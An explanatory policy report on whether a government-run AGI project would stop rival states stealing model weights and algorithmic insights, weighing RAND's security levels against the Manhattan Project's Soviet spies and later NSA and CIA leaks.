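# Would centralizing AGI work under government stop espionage by rivals?

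## What is the claim, and what would count as stopping espionage?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several private companies in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build it. Since 2024 some writers, and one commission that advises Congress, have called for replacing these competing efforts with a single national project owned or directed by the government, or for something close to that. Such a project is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs.

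Proponents of centralization hope to reach AGI before China, and they would rather have an elected government than a chief executive control so powerful a technology. They also want to prevent espionage, meaning the copying of secrets. If a rival state can copy whatever American companies build, the companies' work strengthens the rival about as fast as it strengthens the United States, and proponents argue that only a government project could protect the secrets. Sabotage, such as wrecking a data center, is a different danger with different remedies.

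### What a rival would want to copy

The obvious target is the finished model, a large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a widely cited 2024 study by the research organization RAND, explains the attraction by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief pays only the running costs. The thief also needs the model's architecture (its layout before training), but that is a much smaller secret, and the weights may reveal it. The sums have grown since. AI-related investment in the United States should come close to $600 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments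 and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

A rival might gain as much from stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques or design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, as from stealing model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, reports that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times the computing power for the same result, and a developer two years behind needs eight times as much.

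Important insights can also be quick to explain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the firm Gladstone AI, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Researchers from the leading companies generally said that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

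Whether model weights or research methods matter more depends on when they are stolen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government project to a wide audience with his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought GPT-4's weights were hardly worth guarding, because a thief who didn't know the methods behind them could do little with them. He worried far more about the methods then being developed for AGI. He expected weights to become decisive once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then set thousands of copies to work on the next model and wipe out years of American lead.

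How badly China wants AGI is less settled than proponents tend to assume. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who are working on the whole range of AI from chips to applications. Harris and Harris take a different view, citing a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure that China announced in early 2025 and reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had collected some employees' passports. Even if Chan is right, China could still want a free copy of the best model available, so his point bears more on how much China will spend on stealing than on whether it will steal.

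### Who would own the project, and who would run it

"Centralization" can mean quite different arrangements, the most literal of which is state ownership. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill now before Congress, would require certain AI companies to give a government-managed fund a 50% stake, voting rights and board seats. But the bill would leave the companies separate, and the Congressional Research Service discusses it as a way to share wealth from AI. Half-ownership does not by itself add security measures such as data center guards or background checks on engineers.

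A merged project run by contractors is closer to what most proponents have in mind. In *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says the government might nationalize the work but doesn't have to. He imagines a relationship like the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He is mainly predicting this project, which he expects to start between late 2026 and 2028, and only secondarily recommending it.

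Harris and Harris also want a partnership with industry. If a single department oversees the project, they would choose the Department of Energy, but they would keep it out of daily management because most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving work well. The department would provide high-level supervision and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. The scale of private spending is another reason for a partnership, since the largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris would therefore let private investors keep funding AI progress in return for profits, while the government paid for the protection that investors have little reason to fund.

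A looser arrangement keeps the companies in existence but puts them under government direction. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is closest to this arrangement, despite its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted AI supplies to have a "DX rating", which gives orders top priority in defence procurement. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, likewise reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private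 partnership and gave no specific investment plan.

Ownership matters much less to a spy than how many people and buildings hold the secrets and who can impose rules on them. A merger reduces the number of organizations to protect, but government direction can change the rules without a merger.

In late 2026, the leading American AI developers remain private companies. The federal government has become more willing to intervene in private business. It has bought $8.9 billion of equity in the chipmaker Intel and holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which can carry a veto over major decisions. President Trump has reportedly discussed stakes in AI companies with people in the industry, but the White House had released no details as of July 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service review. The review discusses the question in terms of investment and wealth and does not address espionage.

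### The argument from espionage

Aschenbrenner makes the case most fully. He argues that AI well beyond human ability would determine military power, so a lead of months might settle a conflict. Once Chinese leaders see this, he argues, they will use the full capacity of their intelligence services to steal it. He also says that in 2024 thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected, rated itself at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4.

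Competition makes it hard for companies to fix this themselves. If proper security slows research by 10%, a company that accepts the delay loses ground to its American competitors, even though the country would be much better off with slightly slower research than with faster research that China steals. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, and it is the part of his case that most directly supports some kind of government action.

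The government also has powers that companies lack. It can subject staff to intense vetting, threaten leakers with prison and put soldiers around a building, and the National Security Agency knows from its own work how states break in. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's security record is imperfect, but he concludes that security alone is, "in some sense", sufficient reason for a government project. He cites an unnamed security expert who thinks that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the odds below 10%.

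The argument relies heavily on that estimate, which is one person's judgment with no published method. The government could also, in principle, provide most of the measures Aschenbrenner lists (vetting, guarded data centers, attack drills by the National Security Agency) to several companies. His own examples don't settle the question either. He notes that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an hour's conversation could give away, and he thinks AI companies could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage if they tried. His example of successful secrecy is the physicist Enrico Fermi's reluctant agreement in 1940 to withhold his measurements on graphite, which left German scientists with a wrong result and led them to pursue the wrong approach. But scientists imposed that secrecy on themselves, a year before the full-scale American bomb effort began, and Soviet spies later infiltrated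 the Manhattan Project.

Harris and Harris are even more pessimistic about the companies. They regard all the leading American developers as "almost certainly" penetrated by China, and they advise the government to assume that Beijing already knows every algorithmic secret these companies hold. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they have blacked out many passages, so outsiders can check little of it. But their conclusion is more cautious than their title suggests. They say the existing companies need excellent security whether or not a national project goes ahead. They also think strong defences alone would not be enough, and that a project could survive only alongside a counterintelligence team that goes after foreign spies and disrupts rival programmes.

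People often cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission as the official endorsement of centralizing AGI work under government. The commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and both of the specific measures it proposed concern money and supplies. The recommendation is evidence that officials want to develop AGI quickly, but it contains no security argument. Support for the claim about theft comes instead from Aschenbrenner and from Harris and Harris.

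### Grading attackers and defences

The usual measure of "much better security" is RAND's scale, which sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the attacker's people, money, time and prior access. Each grade has a matching security level for model weights (SL1 to SL5).

| Grade | Attacker (OC) | Matching defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | Likely to thwart them |
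| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Likely to thwart most of them |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Likely to thwart them |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers: about 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Likely to thwart most of them |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: about 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly thwart most of them |

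The wording weakens from "likely" to "plausibly" in the bottom row, which is justified by how RAND built the scales. It interviewed 32 experts on security and AI, who largely agreed about what attackers can do at the first three grades but disagreed more about the top two. Unfortunately, the whole argument about China concerns the top two grades.

A grade-5 operation has ten times the workforce and a hundred times the budget of a grade-4 operation. RAND thinks that even the most advanced states rarely mount grade-5 operations, though they have the resources to mount more. RAND cites a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and the thousand people in a grade-5 operation would be under 1% of that force. Aschenbrenner expects a larger operation, with thousands of employees and billions of dollars. If he is right, an SL5 facility would face a larger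 attack than its designers planned for.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scheme to algorithmic insights, with insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same five grades of attacker. A company could be at level 4 for its weights but level 2 for its insights. Protecting insights takes more work than protecting models, because it requires suitable protection for the models plus further measures. They find that the upper levels may be out of reach without government help. Neither RAND study makes government ownership a condition of any level.

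### What would count as success

Aschenbrenner's conclusion, that a national project would preserve the American lead by stopping theft, holds only if four things are true:

1. A national project would reach much higher security than the companies would reach otherwise.
2. It would get there before the most valuable secrets exist.
3. It would keep both the weights and the insights.
4. A rival that could not steal would stay behind.

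All four must hold, so someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, would have to give the conclusion only a 41% chance.

A sensible test of the first is whether a top-priority Chinese effort, meaning a grade-5 operation, would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Requiring perfect secrecy would be useless because no defence could achieve it. Harris and Harris, who want the project, say that perfect security is impossible.

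Even that may be unachievable. A model in daily use has to run on machines that many people maintain, and an attacker with a thousand specialists and several years needs only one way in. Organizations also tend to resist the isolation and control over suppliers that such protection requires, so they install something weaker and persuade themselves that it is equivalent. If this objection is right, no measures short of never building the model would give 80% protection for two years. The public record is too incomplete to show whether it is right, because the most capable operations seldom come to light. Even if it is, one can still argue for a national project on the grounds that it would lower the odds of theft, or delay it, by more than well-protected companies could.

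The period matters as much as the percentage. If the risk stays constant, an 80% chance of preventing theft for two years (a risk of about 11% a year) falls to 51% over six years, and a 90% chance falls to 73%. Repeated attempts also make a theft more likely. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, but ten independent operations with a 5% chance each would have a 40% chance of at least one success. The owner can't undo the loss, because a thief needs only one good copy of the weights.

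Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. A security expert who works with the leading companies told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years to put in place, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centers because retrofitting the old ones looks unworkable. A project that began when AGI already seemed close would be only partly protected during its most dangerous months. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the possibility that such a project would also draw attacks sooner.

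Insights need a different measure from weights because they leak gradually, through conversations and job moves as well as stolen files. A pass mark for a two-year period does not suit them well. A better measure is the project's lead in months, meaning the time a rival would need to match its present abilities without further theft. On the historical trend, a leak of eight months of algorithmic progress halves the computing power a rival needs to reach a given result. Aschenbrenner also measures by lead, and regards one to two years as a reasonable margin for making AI safe and one to two months as no margin at all.

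A lead can also shrink without theft. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build power plants and data centers much faster than the United States, and he argues that America therefore must not lose its secrets as well. But if China can outbuild the United States and do good research of its own, secrecy alone may not preserve the American lead.

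## What did Soviet spies take from the Manhattan Project, and why did its security fail?

At least five Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, even though few earlier programmes had been so closely guarded. Before the first test explosion in July 1945, they had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

### How the project guarded its secrets

In early 1942 the civilian leaders of the American bomb programme decided to hand it to the Army. They thought the Army could best enforce a "foolproof system of security" in wartime, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history. Aschenbrenner makes much the same argument for a government AGI project.

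General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, spread the work over several sites. Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, while university laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley did much of the research. Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico where barbed wire separated the technical buildings from the houses. The Army censored the mail there from late 1943.

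Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". It meant showing people only what their own job required. Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Managers broke up plant blueprints so that nobody could infer a plant's overall purpose, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. Most members of Congress voted for the project's funding without knowing what it was for.

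The project also had its own counterintelligence unit, which grew from 162 people to 309 in about a year and had 11 branch offices around the country (Tagg, 2016, *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*). The project needed many tens of thousands of workers, and its security staff carried out 400,000 background investigations of candidates. Some agents went undercover, including one who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

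Newspapers and broadcasters agreed in June 1943 not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects, and censors eventually checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Security officers pursued even trivial leaks. When Protestant clergymen in the South began preaching about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The project handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk.

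Many scientists hated compartmentalization. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first urged the government to look into a bomb, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months because people who each held half of an answer could not talk to each other. Groves thought the rules had sped up the work by keeping people to their own tasks. Neither man could prove his case. James Franck, another physicist on the project, probably spoke for many when he accepted that the Army had to be strict but complained of the "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

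### The five spies

Two of the five went to prison. The public learned of the other three only decades later.

| Spy | Post | Publicly exposed | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in the British team at Los Alamos | 1950 | Sentenced to 14 years, served about nine |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | 1950 | Sentenced to 15 years, served about ten |
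| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | 1995 | None |
| George Koval | Soldier working at Oak Ridge | 2007 | None |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician at Los Alamos | 2019 | None |

Klaus Fuchs did by far the most damage. He joined the German Communist Party in 1932, fled the Nazis to Britain the next year and made his career there as a physicist. In 1941 he began work on Britain's atomic project. The following year he volunteered his services to the Russians, according to *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, The National Archives' description of the British security service MI5's file on him. He was already a Soviet source when he came to the United States with a British team in late 1943.

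Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sets off a nuclear explosion. By June 1945 he was telling the Soviets that a plutonium bomb needed implosion, describing the core and other parts of the device, and reporting the expected size of the explosion and the time and place of the first test. He could also explain the design because he had helped to invent it. After the war he kept spying from Harwell, the British nuclear research centre, where he headed theoretical physics.

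British officials had received a Gestapo accusation, passed on through a German consulate, that Fuchs was a communist. The chief constable of Birmingham wrote that the report was "possibly biassed". When MI5 asked about Fuchs's politics in 1941, the chief constable replied that the police knew nothing against him and that his professor, Rudolf Peierls, had vouched for him. The Americans did not check again. Groves accepted the British mission's assurance that British security had cleared everyone on the team. When Fuchs returned for a visit in November 1947, the US Atomic Energy Commission cleared him 16 days after the British request.

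Fuchs was finally identified through Venona, an American programme that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables. He confessed in January 1950 after MI5 interviewed him, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison (*What's the Context?*, British government history blog, 2020).

Theodore Hall was 18 and had just graduated from Harvard when the project hired him in 1944. He also worked on implosion. That October he took leave to spend his birthday in New York, where he and a college friend, Saville Sax, went looking for a Soviet agent. Each found one, though the agents were sceptical until Hall showed them convincing information, according to The Nation. He later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Late in life, he said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb, which he thought could turn the country into a menace like Nazi Germany.

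The Army revoked Hall's clearance in June 1946, but not because it had discovered his spying. A relative had joked in a letter about sending a bomb for Guy Fawkes Day, and officers noticed that Hall had been receiving left-wing publications at Los Alamos, which the censors had missed. Codebreakers identified him as a spy in 1949 or early 1950. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him. It later explained that its only evidence was a decrypted cable and that a trial would have revealed to the Soviets that their code was broken.

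David Greenglass, an Army machinist, gave crude sketches of laboratory experiments to a ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a committed communist. Greenglass's courier, the chemist Harry Gold, had also collected material from Fuchs. Gold's arrest in 1950 led the FBI to Greenglass within weeks, and Greenglass named Rosenberg. A court sentenced Rosenberg and his wife Ethel to death in 1951.

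George Koval was already a Soviet agent when he joined the project. Born in America, he had lived in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and returned to the United States to work for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. When he was drafted into the army, the vetting evidently missed his years in the Soviet Union. At Oak Ridge he had access to information about polonium, which helped to solve a problem with premature detonation in plutonium bombs. How much he passed on is less clear than in Fuchs's case.

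The fifth spy, Oscar Seborer, became known only after the historians Klehr and Haynes worked through declassified FBI files. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes a family with many communists. One brother's sister-in-law had handled mail for people plotting to kill Leon Trotsky. The Army took Seborer in 1942 because of his training in electrical engineering and sent him to Oak Ridge, then to Los Alamos in December 1944.

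What Seborer gave away is disputed. Isidore Needleman, the lawyer who served as his go-between, later told a friend, who was an FBI informant, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a 1947 message from Moscow, apparently about the same group, described the group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the GRU may have run the ring before its sister agency took over in 1945, which could explain the mismatch. The Los Alamos National Laboratory has checked its classified records and thinks Seborer knew a good deal about the firing circuit but had only limited knowledge of the rest.

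Navy officials began to doubt Seborer in 1949 because of his communist associations, but they found no sign of spying. He left the country in July 1951. The FBI learned of his spying in 1955, when he was already behind the Iron Curtain, and agents could not question people freely without exposing the bureau's informant. He died in Moscow in 2015.

The count of five spies may not be final. In the early 1990s, Russian intelligence officers published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes think Perseus was invented to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not yet been publicly exposed.

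### Why the defences failed

Groves's agents did catch spies, mostly by watching American Communists and Soviet officials. In February 1943 they learned that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were giving information to Party members, who passed it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless postings where it could observe them. A year later the FBI discovered a Soviet agent with several contacts at the Chicago laboratory.

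The same method failed at Los Alamos because the scientists met couriers such as Gold instead of Soviet officials, so anyone watching the officials saw nothing unusual. Counterintelligence officers learned about the Los Alamos spying only in the late summer of 1945, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, and it took several more years to identify Fuchs.

Recruitment also produced few warning signs. Fuchs and Hall both approached the Soviets themselves, out of conviction, so colleagues had no advances from a foreign officer to report and neither man had sudden wealth to explain. Vetting could in theory have caught Fuchs, whose Communist Party membership was on record in Germany, but the British discounted the evidence and the Americans relied on the British.

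Compartmentalization worked much better against junior staff than against senior staff. Seborer could describe a circuit and Greenglass could sketch what he saw in a workshop, but Fuchs needed to understand the whole implosion device to do his job, so no need-to-know rule would have kept it from him. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, also let his scientists discuss the design fairly openly among themselves, including at regular colloquia, because he thought this would help them solve problems faster.

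The barriers between sites were stricter. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and the head of the Chicago laboratory agreed on what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could exchange, and they excluded weapons, production reactors and schedules. A spy in Chicago would have struggled to learn how the bomb worked. So bringing the designers together reduced the number of places to guard, but it also let one well-placed person betray nearly everything. A merged AGI project with a core team of a few hundred researchers would have the same problem.

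Groves knowingly took risks with people because he was short of scientists. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled. He ordered Oppenheimer's clearance over a counterintelligence officer's objections, despite Oppenheimer's many communist friends and relatives. That decision seems to have turned out well. The shortage doesn't fully explain how Fuchs got in, though, because nobody on the American side knew his politics were a concern, so nobody weighed them against his talent.

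The officials responsible for security also overestimated their success. In 1944 the project's internal history stated that quick action in each espionage case had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood points out that this was wrong. The officials had counted only the attempts they knew about, and they had stopped most of those. An AGI project that reported no thefts could be making the same error.

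The threat of prison was also weaker than it looks, because some spies went unpunished even after they were identified. The FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, as a Soviet source years before anyone publicly mentioned the Los Alamos spies. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, by Klehr and Haynes, describes how he got away with it. His Soviet handler, Arthur Adams, escaped despite FBI surveillance. In the Hall and Seborer cases, American officials held back from prosecuting partly to protect the secret sources that had identified the men. Prison may also do little to deter people who spy out of belief in a cause.

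### What the security did protect

The project's security system served its original purpose well. The Army built it mainly to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb, and the National Counterintelligence Center reports that project leaders found no evidence of Axis espionage during the war.

German scientists do seem to have been ignorant of the Manhattan Project. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) examines secretly recorded conversations among ten of them, who were being held in an English country house when news of Hiroshima arrived. Werner Heisenberg, the best known, at first thought that some "dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Wellerstein also found an FBI memo from February 1945 about questions that German intelligence had sent to a supposed agent in the United States. German intelligence wanted to know where the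 Americans were making heavy water, which the German reactor programme depended on. Whoever wrote the questions did not know that large American reactors were already using graphite instead.

It is harder to say how much credit American security deserves for this. The supposed agent was working for the FBI, and Germany's foreign intelligence networks were thoroughly compromised. The Germans also believed they were ahead and apparently didn't look very hard. There is even less evidence on Japan. China's intelligence services today resemble neither Germany's nor Japan's, so the Soviet case is the better guide to what a capable and interested state can do.

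Secrecy itself was also a clue that the project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and that nobody was citing his own discovery. He concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Rivals could draw a similar inference if the leading AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, though they hardly need to, since American companies announce their ambitions.

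A less guarded project would probably have leaked more. The project took corrective action in response to more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material, and investigators knew of no further Soviet attempts at Berkeley after the third espionage case there, in 1944. Isolation probably slowed the spies as well. Hall had to take leave from Los Alamos and travel some 2,000 miles to find a Soviet contact, while a disloyal scientist at Berkeley could meet an official from the Soviet consulate across the bay.

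### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Documents that Russia's foreign intelligence service released in 1992 confirm how detailed the stolen information was, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II*.

The spies may have saved Soviet scientists about two years, according to estimates cited in an essay published by FAS. If so, the American monopoly would have lasted about six years without the theft, which shortened it by a third. Two years is the upper end of the lead that Aschenbrenner thinks the United States needs to make AGI safe. Frank Close, a physicist and biographer of Fuchs, gives Fuchs most of the credit for enabling the Soviets to catch up.

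The main reason to think espionage saved the Soviets time is that it let their poorer programme avoid methods that weren't worth trying. The United States had built separate plants for different methods of enriching uranium, at enormous cost, partly because nobody knew which would succeed. Soviet scientists could concentrate on what had worked. They could also compare reports from Fuchs and Hall, who seem not to have known about each other, and trust the points on which the reports agreed.

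But a bomb design is no use without plutonium or enriched uranium. The Soviet Union began the war with no uranium mines, and it had to find ore, build reactors and learn to separate plutonium on an industrial scale. If that work determined when the bomb was ready, the stolen design may have saved less time than it seems, because Soviet physicists could have worked out their own while the plants were being built. Stolen information about production would have mattered more. The scientists also had to repeat many of the measurements and calculations, since the intelligence reports might contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. Wellerstein notes that what Soviet spies knew did not automatically reach the scientists who could use it.

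Some of the information that helped the Soviets was public. In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described the main routes to fissile material. It left out implosion, which the Soviets learned about from Fuchs and Hall. A CIA study of why American analysts failed to predict the Soviet test lists several other advantages, including the work of German scientists, although Russian accounts strongly deny that Germans were responsible for the bomb. The study calls the certainty that a bomb could be built an "incalculable advantage", and no security system could have protected that fact once the United States had used the weapon.

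The two-year figure could therefore be too high or too low. It rests on a judgment about how quickly the Soviet Union would have built a bomb with the Smyth Report and the example of Hiroshima but no spies. Espionage seems to have brought the Soviet bomb forward by about one to three years, and the Soviet Union would probably have built one in the 1950s without it.

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project before the United States had a nuclear monopoly. Fuchs was working for the Soviets in 1942 and Hall from October 1944. The monopoly then lasted for four years after the Soviets obtained its central secret. These dates do not fit Feith's claim to a House committee in 2026, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that the monopoly ended once Soviet spies had got inside the project. Feith uses the comparison to argue for better protection of private AI companies and adds that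 today's laboratories are not hidden in the New Mexico desert, but the laboratory that lost the bomb design was hidden there.

The Americans also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how decisions about diplomacy, military deployments and demobilization depended on that estimate. The CIA's analysts judged how fast a Soviet programme could go from the American one, and so failed to allow for what the Soviets had stolen or read. A country that does not know what it has lost will tend to overestimate its lead. For an AGI project this could itself be dangerous, because the managers might slow down for safety tests, believing they had a two-year lead when they had only six months.

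### What carries over to AGI

Of the Manhattan Project's security problems, those involving people apply most closely to an AGI project. An AGI project would also depend on a few people who understand the most important ideas, and its managers would also be tempted to overlook doubts about anyone exceptionally good. It would rely on other organizations to vet any contractors or allied scientists it brought in. As at Los Alamos, researchers would work faster if they could talk freely.

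Hall's motive might recur as well. FAS suggests that some of the atomic spies wanted a balance of power because they feared what one side might do alone. A national project that openly aims to get AGI before anyone else could provoke the same fear in its own staff. Company researchers can quit, publish their objections or join a competitor. Researchers in a single secret project would have fewer options, and a few might decide that helping a rival was the only one left. This is speculation, but a background check would have found little on Hall, a gifted young physicist with no record of working for the Soviets.

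The Soviet Union was an American ally until the end of the war, an advantage that China lacks. Its large diplomatic staff and purchasing operation in the United States gave cover to intelligence officers, who could tell recruits that Washington was delaying victory over Hitler by withholding information from a partner. The alliance also limited Fuchs's sentence to 14 years, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was friendly at the time. Chinese intelligence has to appeal to recruits in other ways, and American investigators have more reason to watch its officers closely.

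Computers make secrets easier to steal in some ways and easier to protect in others. Fuchs and Hall passed on what they knew over many months, in conversations and written reports, through couriers who might have been caught at any meeting. A spy with the right access could copy model weights far faster, and the copy would be exact. But a modern project can record who opens which file and limit how much data leaves a building. Those controls would do less to protect algorithmic insights, which a researcher can carry out in their head, as Fuchs did with what he knew.

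The biggest difference between atomic and AI espionage is how much work the thief still has to do after the theft. Soviet engineers needed four years after the first American test to turn stolen knowledge into a weapon, largely because they had to produce the plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, and a rival with too few chips would be held back. Stolen insights would leave that rival in something like the Soviet position, with a good design and a large industrial job ahead. Stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb, because the expensive training is already done. The four years that the American monopoly lasted after the bomb design was stolen are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI lead would survive the theft of weights.

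## How well have later classified programmes kept their secrets?

The security rules that the Army improvised for the Manhattan Project grew into a permanent system. People who handle secrets need a clearance, and the most sensitive files are kept on networks separate from the internet. A national AGI project would probably adopt this system. Between 2012 and 2016, the system failed badly at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, two agencies that specialize in stealing other countries' secrets. Hackers also stole the government's files on the people it had vetted.

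| Case | What the thief took | Method | Time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, NSA | About 1.5 million documents | Contractor copied files from two classified networks | Almost 11 months |
| Vault 7, CIA | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, including hacking tools | Employee copied files from a development network | About a year |
| Harold Martin, NSA and other agencies | Papers and digital files, part of a 50-terabyte hoard | Contractor took them home | Nearly 20 years |
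| Shadow Brokers, NSA | Hacking tools | Unknown | Unknown |
| Office of Personnel Management | Vetting records and other data on 21.5 million people | Hackers logged in with a contractor's credentials | About 11 months |

### Insiders on classified networks

Snowden was a systems administrator for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. He started copying files in bulk in July 2012, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), and the NSA learned of the loss only around the time newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013. His methods took no advanced skill. He used two ordinary download programs that the agency kept on its classified networks for administrators, searched colleagues' personal drives, and got several colleagues to share their login credentials.

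Because Snowden's job included moving large batches of files between servers, the copying set off no alarms. Another administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. He got the files out of the building by exploiting a gap in how the site had set up some desktop computers. After he moved to a job at another NSA building, he went back to his old desk after hours to use the same gap.

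The committee was hostile to Snowden, and a critic writing for The Century Foundation called its published summary "aggressively dishonest". Its account of how he took the files is more reliable because it draws on the NSA's forensic reconstruction. The 1.5 million figure is the number of files he removed. Less than a tenth of 1% of them had appeared in the press by August 2016, and the public does not know how many, if any, of the rest reached Russia or China.

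In March 2017, WikiLeaks, an organization that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools, a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken the material a year earlier from the network where programmers built the tools. Users of that network shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It also had not restricted most of the sensitive tools to the people who needed them.

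The network also recorded so little of what users did that the reviewers could not say whether the thief had taken 180 gigabytes or nearly 200 times as much. Yet the network had met all the agency's security requirements. The reviewers blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, which is close to the trade-off Oppenheimer made at Los Alamos. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

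Harold Martin went unnoticed for much longer. He worked for at least seven contractors and began taking secret material home in the late 1990s, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. In August 2016 agents found it in his house, his car and an unlocked shed. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder, and investigators never found proof he had shared anything (Matishak 2026, *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*). His actions still harmed the government, because it often has to treat such material as compromised and change or abandon the programmes involved.

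### Hacking tools that escaped

Two weeks before Martin's arrest, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered NSA hacking tools for sale online. It later published many of them for free. One, EternalBlue, exploited flaws in Windows. North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files for ransom and infected 200,000 organizations in 150 countries. Russian hackers built EternalBlue into NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026).

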